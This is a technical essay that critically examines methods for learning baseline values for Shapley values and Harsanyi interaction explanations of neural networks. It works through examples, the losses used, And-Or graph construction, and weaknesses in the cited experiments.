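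The number of patterns in a function also depends on how one writes it. They point out that 3.2x₁x₂ + 1.5x₃(x₄ − 1) has two patterns as written and three after multiplying out the bracket. They choose two by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest account. They therefore define the correct baseline partly by its simplicity. Tests against it can show that a method finds the simplest baseline, but not that the simplest baseline is the right one.

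### Copying the input

They define the best baseline in general as the one that minimises the total number of salient patterns across the samples. For a single sample, a baseline that copies the whole input meets this definition, because it leaves only the dividend of the empty set.

In the example at (3, 4), four baselines each leave exactly one non-zero dividend, equal to c. The baseline (2, 3) assigns it to {x₁, x₂}, (3, 3) to {x₂}, (2, 4) to {x₁}, and (3, 4) to the empty set. The corresponding Shapley values are (0.5c, 0.5c), (0, c), (c, 0) and (0, 0). All four baselines produce one pattern if the empty set counts as a pattern. Otherwise (3, 4), which copies the whole input, produces the fewest because it has none.

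The same thing happens with every function. Numerical analysts use the same expansion, which they call the anchored decomposition, to approximate functions of many variables. *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement* (2019) traces it back to at least 1969 and describes it as fixing a reference point, the anchor, and writing the function as a sum of terms that each depend on one subset of the variables. The anchor is the baseline, and the terms evaluated at the input are the Harsanyi dividends. According to *Effective dimension of some weighted pre-Sobolev spaces with dominating mixed partial derivatives* (2017), every term that involves variable j is zero when x_j equals its anchor value. If the baseline equals the input, only the constant term can be nonzero, so defining the right baseline as the one that gives the fewest patterns requires some further restriction.

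One restriction is to use the same baseline for all samples, since a single baseline can't equal every sample. If we add the sample (5, 7) to the example, the baseline (3, 4) leaves one non-zero dividend for the first sample and four for the second. The correct baseline leaves one for each, so it has the lower total, two compared with five.

Sharing works less well when a variable nearly always has the same value. Suppose f = x₁x₂, and each variable is independently 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. If we don't count the empty set, the correct baseline (0, 0) gives an average of p² patterns per sample, and the wrong baseline (1, 1) gives (1 − p)(3 − p). The wrong baseline gives fewer patterns whenever p is above 0.75. At p = 0.9, it averages 0.21 patterns, while the correct baseline averages 0.81.

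Ren, Zhou and colleagues' formula does include the empty set, so the correct baseline scores best in this example for every p below 1. But they also allow each sample to have its own baseline, in which case including the empty set isn't enough. For the two products at (4, 1, 1), using the input itself as the baseline leaves only the constant 4, while every baseline that differs from the input in all variables leaves at least three patterns.

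### What carries over to a trained network

A trained network isn't a single product, so Theorems 3 and 4 don't tell us how many patterns it has under any baseline. *Constructive Approximation of High-Dimensional Functions with Small Efficient Dimension* (2024) does give a limit that holds for all functions. If a function is a sum of terms that each depend on certain variables, its anchored decomposition needs only those sets of variables and their subsets. For example, if a network processed x₁ and x₂ together, processed x₃ and x₄ together and added the two results, no baseline could produce the pattern {x₁, x₃}. But this limit is weak for most networks because their later layers combine nearly all the variables.

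A network may also have no correct baseline. For example, the function e^(x₁ + x₂) is the product of e^x₁ and e^x₂, and neither factor is ever zero. Any baseline that differs from the input in both variables therefore gives three patterns. If the sum in the exponent has n variables, a baseline that differs from the input in all of them gives 2^n − 1 patterns.

That long list describes a short formula, so the number of patterns can be a poor measure of how complicated a function is. *Cut Rank of Coalitional Value Tensors Counts Cross-Cut Harsanyi Interactions* (Katar, 2026) studies another measure, the cut rank. To compute it, one divides the variables into two groups and puts the outputs for all masked samples in a table, with a row for each way of masking one group and a column for each way of masking the other. The cut rank is the rank of this table, which is the smallest number of row-times-column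 products that add up to it. Katar shows that multiplicative functions have 2^n − 1 non-zero dividends but a cut rank of 2 however the variables are divided, so by this measure a product stays simple even when a wrong baseline breaks it into an exponential number of patterns.

In practice, trained networks have far fewer salient patterns than the theorems' worst case. *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?* (2026) typically found no more than about 50 per sample. *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns* (2026) masked ten regions in each of 1,000 photographs with a fixed baseline vector and found that very few of the 1,023 possible combinations mattered. Both also count OR patterns, which have an effect when any one member is visible, and the second study fitted its patterns with an objective that favours short lists. These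 results make an exponential explosion of large patterns unlikely, even with an unoptimised baseline, but they don't show how many of the patterns found are fragments of larger ones. Finding out would require counting again on the same network with a different baseline.

There are also theorems about sparsity that are meant for trained networks, but they describe quite different functions. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) restates three conditions that together guarantee few AND patterns:

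- The network has no patterns above a certain size.
- Its average confidence rises as more of the input becomes visible.
- Its confidence stays fairly stable under masking.

A single product with the correct baseline has only one pattern, yet it violates the last condition because masking any variable makes the output zero. The conditions are therefore sufficient but not necessary. They also don't identify a correct baseline, because a network could meet them under several baselines.

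The anchor also matters to numerical analysts, who usually keep only the terms with few variables. In *On ANOVA expansions and strategies for choosing the anchor point*, Gao and Hesthaven (2010) report that the accuracy of such expansions depends sensitively on the anchor. *ANOVA Gaussian process modeling for high-dimensional stochastic computational models* (2019) uses the mean of the inputs as the anchor. Numerical analysts judge an anchor by the error over the whole range of inputs, so an anchor that matches one input has no automatic advantage.

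Judging a baseline by how well single variables and pairs approximate the function can favour the opposite baseline from the one Ren, Zhou and colleagues would choose. For x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅, a zero baseline gives a single pattern of five variables, so an approximation that keeps only single variables and pairs predicts zero everywhere. A baseline of 0.5 gives 32 terms, but if the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the terms with one or two variables capture part of the function.

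## Learning baselines for Shapley values

Nobody can read the constants d_j off a trained network, so its baseline values must come from somewhere else. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Baseline Values for Shapley Values*, proposed finding them by optimisation. This was the first version of the paper that contains the theorems in the previous section; Ren and colleagues published the final version in 2023. As a formula, their goal of the fewest salient patterns across all samples is:

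r* = argmin over r of Σ_x |{S ⊆ N : |w_S(x | r)| > τ}|

Here w_S(x | r) is the dividend of the set S in sample x under the baseline r, and τ is the threshold for a salient pattern.

### From a count to a loss

Minimising this count directly is impractical for all but small inputs. Each candidate baseline requires computing the dividends of all 2^n sets, which is 4,096 for a table with 12 columns and about 10^236 for the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit. The count also changes only when a dividend crosses the threshold, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and gradient descent cannot minimise it.

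Theorem 4 suggested a substitute. Since a wrong baseline breaks a large pattern into many smaller ones, one can penalise the small ones:

Σ_x Σ_{|S| ≤ k} |w_S(x | r)|

For images, even this sum has too many terms. Ren and colleagues therefore replaced it with quantities that they could estimate by sampling. The marginal benefit of variable i in a context S is the change in the output when i becomes visible alongside the variables in S:

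Δv_i(S) = v(x_{S∪{i}}) − v(x_S) = sum over all L ⊆ S of w_{L∪{i}}

The second equality holds because each output is the sum of the dividends of the visible sets, and the dividends of sets without i cancel. A context of m variables therefore involves only patterns of at most m + 1 variables. The Shapley value of order m, φ_i^(m), is the average of Δv_i(S) over all contexts of size m. The ordinary Shapley value is the average of φ_i^(m) over orders 0 to n − 1.

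They built two losses from these quantities. L_Shapley penalises the absolute size of φ_i^(m) for every variable and every order up to a limit λ. L_marginal penalises the absolute size of each marginal benefit, for contexts up to the same limit. The two differ when effects cancel. If a variable raises the output by 1 in one context and lowers it by 1 in another context of the same size, the average is zero, so neither effect adds to L_Shapley, but both add to L_marginal.

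The function (x₁ − 2)(x₂ − 3), evaluated at the single sample (3, 4), shows the effect of the limit λ. With λ = 0, the loss covers only the empty context and so penalises only the lowest order. The baseline (1, 1) gives marginal benefits of −4 and −3, so its loss is 7. The correct baseline (2, 3) has a loss of 0, but so does (3, 4), which copies the input. With λ = 1, the loss penalises every order, including the genuine two-variable pattern. It rises to 12 for (1, 1) and 2 for (2, 3) but stays at 0 for the copy, which therefore has the lowest loss for this sample.

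In the experiments, λ was half the number of variables for synthetic functions and tables, and a fifth for images. Half is not especially low, since with 12 variables it allows contexts of six, which involve patterns of up to seven variables.

For trained networks, L_Shapley used the log-odds of the correct class as the output. L_marginal instead used the activations in the second-to-last layer, because these provide gradients from many dimensions at once and speed up learning. With these activations, L_marginal simplifies the input's effects on a hidden layer, which isn't quite the same as simplifying an explanation of the network's output.

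The method sampled 100 contexts for each variable and order instead of using all of them. On one graphics card, learning the baselines took about an hour for a network with 12 inputs and almost four hours for ResNet-20, an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10.

### Recovering known baselines

To test whether minimizing the losses yields correct baselines, Ren and colleagues generated 100 random functions of variables that are either 0 or 1. The functions combine sums, products, powers and the sigmoid, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. They defined a variable's correct baseline as the value that switches off the pattern it belongs to. For example, sigmoid(3x₁x₂ − 3x₃ − 1.5) exceeds 0.5 only when x₁ and x₂ are 1 and x₃ is 0, so the correct baselines are 0, 0 and 1.

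Learning started from 0, 0.5 or 1 for all variables, and a learned value counted as correct if it ended within 0.5 of the right answer. The same test was run on the 61 usable variables in Tsang and colleagues' functions.

| Starting value | Synthetic, L_Shapley | Synthetic, L_marginal | Tsang, L_Shapley | Tsang, L_marginal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.06% | 98.06% | 88.52% | 86.89% |
| 0.5 | 98.70% | 98.14% | 91.80% | 91.80% |
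| 1 | 98.70% | 98.14% | 90.16% | 90.16% |

These figures are less impressive than they look because a constant guess would also score well. In the 20 synthetic functions printed in the paper's appendix, the correct value is 0 for 187 of 217 variables, or 86%. In the Tsang functions, the lower of the two possible values is correct for 41 of 61 variables, or 67%, and the learned baselines got between 53 and 56 right. Learning improved on a constant guess in both cases, and by a wider margin on the Tsang functions, even though its accuracy was lower there. The runs that started from 1 are the most convincing evidence because most of the values had to cross the midpoint to count as correct.

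According to the paper, the remaining errors on the Tsang functions came from a few functions that had no salient patterns. When there is no pattern to switch off, the loss provides little information for learning the baseline.

### Correct Shapley values

The next test checked the attributions on functions made of sums and products, with each input variable set to 1 with probability 0.7 and to 0 otherwise. A Shapley value counted as correct if it was within 0.01 of the answer key.

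| Source of the baseline values | Correct Shapley values |
|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues' method | 100% |
| Zero | 82.88% |
| Random draws, as in SHAP | 81.25% |
| Mean | 72.63% |
| Conditional draws | 66.00% |
| Kernel SHAP | 33.88% |

SHAP is a popular method for computing Shapley values, and Kernel SHAP is a faster approximation of it. The appendix describes the best-performing values as "the optimal baseline values defined in this paper", which leaves unclear whether the researchers learned them or took them from the formulas. If they took them from the formulas, the 100% result would follow from the definitions.

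In the original collection of functions, zero was the correct baseline for every variable, so a zero baseline would have scored 100% too. The researchers added subtractions to prevent this. Some of the gap in scores between the zero baseline and their method therefore reflects how many subtractions they added.

A bigger problem is the answer key, which divides the effect of each term in the formula equally among that term's variables. For 3.2x₁x₂ + 1.5x₃(x₄ − 1) at (1, 1, 1, 0), this gives 1.6, 1.6, −0.75 and −0.75. A zero baseline gives 1.6, 1.6, −1.5 and 0, so its values for x₃ and x₄ count as errors. But if we multiply out the bracket, the formula becomes 3.2x₁x₂ + 1.5x₃x₄ − 1.5x₃, and the same rule gives the zero baseline's values. The key is therefore right only if the factored form, which has fewer terms, is the right way to write the function.

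Sometimes counting terms doesn't settle the matter either. Another of their functions is

−2.62x₁ − 5x₃ − 1.98x₆(x₄ − 0.94) + 1.15(x₅ − 0.91) − 4.23x₇

with x₁ = 0 and every other input equal to 1. The key gives x₅ a score of 0.10, so the zero baseline's 1.15 counts as an error. Yet 1.15(x₅ − 0.91) − 5x₃ is equal to 1.15x₅ − 5(x₃ + 0.2093). That version has just as many patterns, and it makes 1.15 the correct score for x₅. For a variable that acts on its own, the "correct" baseline depends on where the author of the formula put the constant.

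The scores for the comparison methods also look doubtful. In the same function, random draws should give x₇ a score of −4.23 times the gap between 1 and the average draw, which is −1.27 if the draws average 0.7. The paper reports −0.010, which would require draws almost always equal to the input. The variables in this test were also independent, so conditional draws and ordinary random draws have the same distribution. Exact calculations would therefore have given both methods the same accuracy, instead of 66% and 81.25%. The difference has to come from the implementations, so these results are weak evidence about the methods.

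### A decision tree for digits

For images, Ren and colleagues built a decision tree for each MNIST digit. The tree sums the brightness of the pixels that are bright in the digit's average image, subtracts a constant and applies a steep sigmoid to get a probability. The correct attribution divides the log-odds equally among these pixels and gives all others zero. Learned baselines gave the correct score for 96.84% of pixels, against 93.37% for SHAP's randomly drawn baselines, 92.99% for zero baselines and 92.93% for mean baselines.

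In a second version of the tree, a pixel also had to be bright in the image itself to enter the sum. The learned baselines then lost their advantage, and all four methods scored between 90.82% and 90.87%. Every method does so well probably because most pixels of a digit are dark in the average picture and have a correct score of zero.

The researchers regard the bright pixels as one large AND pattern because losing any of them could push the probability below one half. But they explained the log-odds. Taking log-odds undoes the sigmoid, leaving a constant plus a separate contribution from each pixel, so no pattern contains more than one pixel, whatever the baseline. The tree is therefore not evidence that learned baselines prevent large patterns from being split, which is the method's purpose.

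### Trained networks and the metric R

None of these functions is a trained network. The most direct evidence about the complexity of explanations for real networks comes from two small experiments. On a network that predicts income from 12 columns of census data, patterns with few variables were weaker with learned baselines than with a zero baseline. A plot of the effects in 20 samples from a German credit dataset shows that learned baselines also reduced the number of salient patterns.

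For the census network, the researchers divided the average pattern strength at each order by v(x_N) − v(x_∅), the difference between the outputs on the full input and on the fully masked one. This difference also depends on the baseline, so a baseline could lower the ratio by increasing the difference without removing any patterns. The reduction in the number of salient patterns is therefore better evidence of a simpler explanation.

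Learning produced similar baselines whether it started from zero or from the mean, except for a few variables with more than one good solution. On both tables, the resulting attributions resembled those from methods that draw random values from the data, while attributions from zero and mean baselines often disagreed with all the others. In one census example, the learned baseline gave a person's occupation more influence than their marital status. The researchers note that this fits everyday experience, but the network may not have learned to weigh the two that way.

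For images, they used the ratio of leftover effects on which the zero baseline scored 1.17 for MNIST. They call it R:

R = average over images of (Σ_S |w′_S| − Σ_S |w_S^noise|) / Σ_S |w_S|

The test divided each image into 64 squares, which gives about 1.8 × 10^19 possible patterns per image, so the totals have to be estimates. The dividends w_S come from the original image, w′_S from an image with some squares masked, and w_S^noise from white noise. The learned baselines had the lowest (best) R on both datasets, below 0.30 for the mean on MNIST and 0.40 for conditional draws on CIFAR-10.

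This result is not fully independent of the training objective. The learning method minimises the strength of small patterns, and R sums the strength of patterns of all sizes, including small ones, so the training itself favours a low R.

But R would penalize a baseline that copies the image, a degenerate solution that the learning objective rewards. If the researchers had masked the squares with the same baseline that they used to compute the dividends, masking could only have removed patterns, and R could never exceed 1. The zero baseline's R exceeded 1 on MNIST, so they must have computed the dividends against some other reference. Masking with a copy of the image would then leave all the patterns in place. In a separate check, the average dividend was 5.53 in ordinary input and 0.23 in noise, which would give a copy an R of about 0.96. However, the value of R depends on this second choice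 of baseline.

### Recovering images from adversarial examples

Another experiment is relevant to whether the learning drifts towards that solution. Ren and colleagues used adversarial examples as the starting baselines, which are images with a small, deliberate change that makes a network misclassify them. They then learned the baselines with L_marginal and counted the result as a success if the learned baseline was closer to the original image than the adversarial example was.

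| Network and dataset | Distance from adversarial example to original | Distance from learned baseline to original |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 2.33 | 0.43 |
| AlexNet, MNIST | 2.53 | 1.15 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 1.19 | 1.11 |

They interpret this as the learned baseline removing abnormal patterns that the attack had added. This success is odd because the method's baselines are meant to represent absence, yet on LeNet the learned baseline was nearly a picture of the digit it was supposed to remove.

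The pull towards the input would explain this. If the loss were computed on the original image, a baseline identical to that image would have zero loss, so the optimisation would move directly towards it. If the loss were computed on the adversarial example, the starting baseline would already have zero loss, so the optimisation would not change it. The researchers' explanation fits less well, because they attribute the effect of adversarial changes to patterns with many variables, while the loss for images mainly penalises patterns with few.

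The experiment doesn't prove that the baselines were copying the original, because all of them started close to it and the one for ResNet-20 moved only about 7% closer. A better test would start the baseline from one digit and compute the loss on another. If the baseline turned into the second digit, copying would be the obvious explanation.

### Occam's razor

Most of these tests are circular because their reference answers depend on the assumption that the simplest explanation is correct. Ren and colleagues base that assumption on Occam's razor, arguing that the explanation with the fewest patterns "may potentially represent the essence of the DNN's inference logic".

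Each baseline produces its own masked samples, so two baselines give explanations of different facts. Occam's razor is a reasonable way to choose between two explanations of the same facts, but it isn't a way to choose which facts to explain.

One solution would be a standard of correctness that doesn't involve baselines. *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores*, by Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, discusses scores based on abductive explanations, which are minimal sets of features whose values guarantee the prediction whatever values the other features take. The paper points out that even exact SHAP scores can mislead about which features have more influence.

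For the function x₁x₂ at (1, 1), where each variable can be 0 or 1, neither variable guarantees an output of 1 on its own, so the only abductive explanation contains both. The baselines (0, 0) and (1, 0) each give one pattern, so counting patterns doesn't distinguish them. But (0, 0) gives credit to both variables and (1, 0) gives none to x₁, so (0, 0) agrees better with the abductive explanation. It is also the correct baseline under Ren and colleagues' definition, so the abductive explanation supports their answer independently of that definition.

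### Conditional draws as the alternative

Learned baselines also leave the masked samples unrealistic. Ren and colleagues argue that their method eases this problem because its baselines activate as few patterns as possible, including abnormal ones. But an image with learned colours in some of its squares can still look unlike anything in the training data, and the network may respond weakly to it for that reason. Conditional sampling avoids this problem by averaging the network's output over inputs that share the visible values.

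The researchers reject conditional draws partly because of the computation required, since each of the 2^n sets of visible variables needs its own distribution. They also object that the resulting Shapley values violate two of the standard conditions, linearity and a zero score for unused variables. The example in which x gets half the credit even though the model ignores it supports this objection.

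The objection about linearity is weaker. An average over conditional draws is linear in the network's output if the list of variables is fixed. Sundararajan and Najmi get a violation by changing the list. They treat y² as a function of y alone, x as a function of x alone, and y² + x as a function of both. In their data, y scores about 22.5 for y² but 13.25 for y² + x, even though the added term doesn't involve y.

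In *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022) looked for a compromise between fixed baselines and conditional draws. They derived what they call a joint baseline value function from a set of axioms.

Sparse data cause a more practical difficulty for conditional draws. Suppose that each of an input's values is unique in the dataset, as often happens with continuous measurements. Once any variable is visible, the only matching record is the input itself. The first variable to become visible therefore gets all the credit, and averaging over all the orders gives every variable the same score. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that a tiny amount of noise in their diabetes data would be enough to give all ten variables equal scores, even though their model uses only three of them.

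Every masked sample is perfectly realistic, but the explanation is as long as it can be. Let D be the difference between the output on the input and the average output. Every non-empty set of visible variables gives the same output, so the dividend of a non-empty set S is D if S has an odd number of variables and −D if it has an even number. With ten variables, the explanation has 1,023 patterns of equal strength, whereas the same linear model needs only three single-variable patterns under a fixed baseline.

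Sundararajan and Najmi tried to reduce this problem by treating values within 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations of each other as equal. The scores changed with this threshold, so conditional draws replace the choice of a baseline with a choice about how to model the data.

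## And-Or graphs: counting patterns, nodes and edges as the baseline is learned

Ren, Li and colleagues learned baselines for a different purpose, which was to draw the reasons for a network's output as a graph small enough to read. Most of their inputs have eight to twelve variables. For example, they cut each MNIST digit by hand into eight parts and treated each part as one variable. With so few variables, they could compute every dividend and penalise all of them, so they didn't need the low-order losses of the previous section.

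### From patterns to a graph

The graph begins with three layers. The bottom layer has a node for each input variable, which is on when the variable is visible and off when it has its baseline value. The middle layer has a node for each pattern, with an edge to each of the pattern's members, and this node is on only if all the members are on. The top node is called an OR node, which gives the And-Or graph its name, but it adds up the effects of the patterns that are on.

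To choose the patterns, the method starts with all 2^n sets and repeatedly removes the one whose removal adds least to the squared error over the masked samples. It leaves the remaining dividends at their original values, because refitted values would no longer have a meaning in game theory. This makes a graph of a given size less accurate than it could be. For example, for the function 2x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂ at (1, 1) with a zero baseline, dropping the pair's pattern gives a total squared error of 4 over the four masked samples. Refitting the constant and the two remaining effects would reduce it to 1.

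The next step is to find groups of variables that appear together in several patterns and give each group its own node. Suppose a network has three patterns, {x₁, x₄, x₅}, {x₂, x₄, x₅} and {x₃, x₄, x₅}, each with an effect of 1. In the three-layer graph, each pattern needs three edges, one to each of its variables. If we add a node for the pair {x₄, x₅}, each pattern needs only two edges, one to its remaining variable and one to the pair. The pair also needs two edges, to x₄ and x₅.

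| | Three layers | With a node for {x₄, x₅} |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 9 | 10 |
| Edges below the patterns | 9 | 8 |
| Edges from the patterns to the output | 3 | 3 |
| Description length | 9.28 | 6.63 |

Grouping variables doesn't change the graph's predictions, so the simplified graph is just as faithful. A group of g variables that appears in k patterns replaces kg edges with k + g. Grouping a pair therefore saves no edges if only two patterns contain the pair, and one edge if three do.

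The last row of the table is the quantity that Ren, Li and colleagues minimise. They follow the minimum description length principle, which prefers whatever summary of the data takes the least space to write down. Each building block m, a variable or a group, gets a share p(m) in proportion to the total strength of the patterns that use it directly. The description length is

L = κ · [−Σ p(m) ln p(m)] + average over patterns of [−Σ ln p(m) over the pattern's blocks]

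where stronger patterns count for more in the average, and κ is 10 divided by the total strength of all the patterns. The first part measures the cost of the list of blocks, and the second the cost of writing the patterns with them. At each step, the algorithm adds the group that shortens the description most per variable in the group. It stops when no group shortens the description, or when the best one belongs to only one pattern.

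Shortening the description doesn't always make the graph smaller, because the formula doesn't count the edges inside a group. If only the first two patterns in the example existed, adding the pair would shorten the description from 10.64 to 7.28, but it would add one node and leave the number of edges unchanged. Of the three counts in this section, only the number of patterns doesn't depend on the grouping.

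### The loss and the limit on movement

Ideally, the researchers would minimise the squared error for a fixed maximum number of patterns. Since a count gives gradient descent nothing to follow, they replace it with the sum of the absolute effects, known as an L1 penalty:

L(r, Ω) = Σ_S [v(x_S) − Y(x_S)]² + λ Σ_{S in Ω} |w_S|

Here r is the baseline, Ω is the set of patterns in the graph, Y is the graph's output and λ is the weight of the penalty. The paper calls the squared-error term unfaithfulness.

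The L1 penalty works well when the fragments of a pattern have opposite signs. For (x₁ − 2)(x₂ − 3) at (3, 4), the baseline (1, 1) gives effects of 2, −4, −3 and 6, whose absolute values sum to 15. The baseline (2, 3) gives only one nonzero effect, 1.

The penalty works less well when the fragments have the same sign. The effects, including that of the empty set, always add up to the network's output on the full input, so the penalty can't be smaller than the size of that output. It reaches this minimum whenever all the effects have the same sign, however many there are. For x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅ with every input equal to 1, a zero baseline leaves one pattern and a baseline of 0.5 leaves 32 sets with equal effects, but the penalty is 1 for both and for every baseline in between. Minimising it therefore doesn't move the baseline towards zero. If we leave out the empty set, the penalty becomes 1 − r₁r₂r₃r₄r₅,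 which falls as the baseline moves away from zero and towards the input.

The baseline starts at each variable's mean for tabular data and text, and at black for MNIST. In the main experiment, each baseline value could be at most a tenth of a standard deviation from the variable's mean (a squared distance of 0.01 times the variance), which keeps the baseline from copying most inputs.

The same limit can also exclude the best baseline, so the method may find an explanation much more complex than the simplest one available. A variable that is 0 or 1 equally often has a mean and a standard deviation of 0.5, so its baseline could move only between 0.45 and 0.55. The correct baseline values for the synthetic functions in the previous section were 0 and 1, so this search could not have found them. For the product of five variables, every baseline in that range would split the single pattern into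 32 parts.

### The effect on the counts

The main experiment used a dataset for detecting commercials on television news channels. Each sample has ten variables, which form 1,024 possible sets. The network had five layers of 100 neurons and was 79.86% accurate. For 20 random samples, the researchers computed the effect of every set with the mean baseline and with the learned one, divided each effect by the largest, and plotted a histogram. The learned baseline generally produced fewer strong patterns.

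Dividing by the largest effect makes the result harder to interpret. If the effects are 10, 5 and 5, their relative strengths are 1, 0.5 and 0.5. If a new baseline doubles the largest effect to 20 but leaves the other two at 5, the relative strengths of those two fall to 0.25. The histogram then looks sparser, although the smaller patterns affect the output as much as before.

An experiment in the appendix comes closer to measuring complexity. Ren, Li and colleagues saved the baseline after each epoch, or round of learning, and recomputed the effects. They took the smallest set of patterns that explained more than 70% of the effects, built the And-Or graph from it, and counted the graph's patterns, nodes and edges. According to the paper, learning the baseline "significantly simplified" the graph.

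Both results appear only as curves, and the text gives no figures for how many patterns, nodes or edges disappeared. The networks are also small. The plots for the television data cover graphs with up to about 30 nodes and 70 edges, and the researchers say their method is still far from computationally efficient. The experiments support the direction of the effect on small networks, but they don't establish a typical percentage reduction.

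The 70% requirement is meant to keep faithfulness equal, but the ratio of explained effects does this poorly, because it ignores the masked samples and large effects of opposite sign can raise it. The earlier example, (x₁ − 2)(x₂ − 3), has an output of 1 at (3, 4). With the baseline (1, 1), the greedy removal procedure reaches a graph with the patterns {x₁} and {x₁, x₂}, whose effects are −4 and 6. The ratio is 10/(10 + 1), or 91%, yet the graph predicts an output of 2, twice the true value, and is wrong on the other three masked samples too. With the baseline (2, 3), a single pattern is exact on all four. Both graphs pass the 70% test, so a plot of pattern counts would show the drop from two patterns to one but not the improvement in accuracy. In other cases, the ratio could also hide a loss of accuracy.

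The paper's example graphs, for two sentences and a digit, have much higher ratios, between 95.80% and 99.12%. Counting patterns, nodes and edges at ratios that high would test more strictly whether the learned baseline removes patterns that matter.

For networks trained on census data and on simple formulas, adding layers did not consistently make the And-Or graphs larger.

### Adversarial training

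Adversarial training also produced smaller graphs, by changing the network instead of the baseline. It trains the network on adversarial examples. The attack that generated these examples took 20 small steps and could change each variable by up to 0.1 standard deviations. On the television data, adversarially trained networks had graphs with fewer nodes and edges than normally trained ones, and explaining the same share of their effects took fewer patterns.

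The researchers also trained pairs of networks that differed only in their random starting weights, and compared their effects for the same input. They measured similarity by taking the smaller of the two absolute effects for each set, summing these, and dividing by the sum of the larger ones, so a value of 1 means the absolute effects are identical.

| Network | Training | Television | Census | Bike rentals |
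|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers | Normal | 0.60 | 0.49 | – |
| Two layers | Adversarial | 0.61 | 0.63 | – |
| Five layers | Normal | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| Five layers | Adversarial | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Five layers with skip connections | Normal | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Five layers with skip connections | Adversarial | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

In every comparison, adversarial training made the two networks' patterns more similar. The patterns that remained were therefore less likely to be accidents of one training run. This similarity is better evidence than a lower count alone, because two networks could each have few patterns but different ones.

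Adversarial training sometimes made the predictions worse. The two-layer network's accuracy on the television data fell from 83.11% to 78.49%, and the five-layer network's squared error on bike rentals rose by 43%, though the five-layer network became slightly more accurate on the television data. Learning a baseline doesn't change the network, so it can't harm the predictions or make the network simpler. It can shrink the graph only by changing how we describe the network, whereas a smaller graph after adversarial training with a fixed baseline reflects a change in the network itself.

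### A moving target

The complete list of 2^n effects matches the masked samples under any baseline, so learning the baseline leaves its unfaithfulness at zero and changes only the penalty. Ren, Li and colleagues therefore call this the "safest" way to reduce their loss. But the graph uses only a short list of effects, and the error of that list can rise or fall as the baseline changes.

The paper's faithfulness scores are also for the complete list. On the television data, the average squared error was 9.4 × 10⁻¹² for the dividends and 125.5 for Shapley values. The dividends' error is just rounding error in an identity that 1,024 numbers satisfy exactly, so it doesn't apply to a graph with 30 patterns. There are only ten Shapley values, and the formula for their error omits the constant v(x_∅), which must be added to their sum to match the output.

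Even for the complete list, zero error doesn't make two baselines comparable, because each has its own masked samples. If learning changes all ten baseline values of a television sample, all of its 1,024 masked samples except the original become different inputs. The graph may be smaller after learning because the network's outputs on these new inputs are easier to describe.

Even if the baseline moves so little that the network's outputs hardly change, a dividend can change a lot. The dividend of a set of k variables adds and subtracts 2^k outputs. For all ten variables, 1,023 of the 1,024 outputs come from masked samples, so if each of those changes by up to ε, the dividend could change by up to 1,023ε. The number of patterns may therefore fall sharply while the network's outputs on the masked samples stay almost the same.

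In that case, the shorter explanation would also approximately match the original outputs, and one could find a similar explanation by allowing small errors without changing the baseline. *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs* (Li and Zhang, 2023) describes such a method. It allows the explanation to differ from each masked output by a small amount, for instance 5% of the difference between the outputs on the full and the fully masked input, and minimises the total size of the effects within these limits.

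Li and Zhang also shorten explanations by adding OR patterns. In their example, either "boring" or "disappointing" is enough to make a film review negative. Describing this with AND patterns takes three effects of equal size: a negative one for each word, and a positive one for the pair so that the effect isn't counted twice. For n such words, it takes 2^n − 1 AND patterns but only one OR pattern. This saving comes from using a second kind of pattern to describe the same outputs, so the objection about moving targets doesn't apply to it.

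A test on functions with known patterns doesn't answer the objection either, because it doesn't test a learned baseline. Ren, Li and colleagues recovered every pattern in 100 sums of products such as x₁x₃ + x₃x₄x₅ + x₄x₆, where each variable is 0 or 1. On similar functions with various coefficients, the effect sizes also matched. Matching them requires a zero baseline, because a baseline of 0.5 would give {x₁, x₃} an effect of 0.25 instead of 1 in the example above. The test therefore confirms only that the dividends work when the baseline is already correct.

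Later theory from the same group also depends on the baseline. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives* (Ren, Gao et al., 2023) attributes the small number of patterns to the task rather than the network's architecture, arguing that tasks with partly hidden inputs require smooth behaviour under masking. The proof relies on the three sparsity conditions listed earlier. Two of these concern confidence on masked samples, so whether a network meets them depends on the baseline values that replace the hidden variables. The number of patterns therefore depends on the network, the input and the baseline together.

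*Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs*, a 2024 paper from the same group, defines faithfulness as a match between a few salient patterns and the network's outputs on all masked samples, but adds that such a match doesn't mean the patterns explain all of the network's inference logic. The group's earlier paper, *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* (2023), notes that no theory guarantees that a salient pattern represents a meaningful concept that transfers to other samples.

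### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

A fair comparison of two baselines would use the same network, the same inputs and the same rule for deciding which patterns count. But under the usual rule, which Ren, Gao and colleagues use, a pattern is salient if its effect is more than 5% of the largest one, so the threshold changes whenever the baseline changes the largest effect. A threshold in units of the output, such as 0.1 in log-odds, wouldn't change. The comparison should also report the output on the fully masked sample, because a baseline whose output is already close to the prediction leaves a smaller difference to explain.

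Holding the outputs fixed is harder. If both explanations list every pattern, testing each on the other baseline's masked samples always gives the same error. Each list reproduces its own outputs exactly, so its error on the other's samples is the difference between the two sets of outputs. For 2x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂ at (1, 1), the outputs are 0, 2, 1 and 5 with a zero baseline and 2, 3.5, 3 and 5 with a baseline of one half. The total squared error is 10.25 in both directions.

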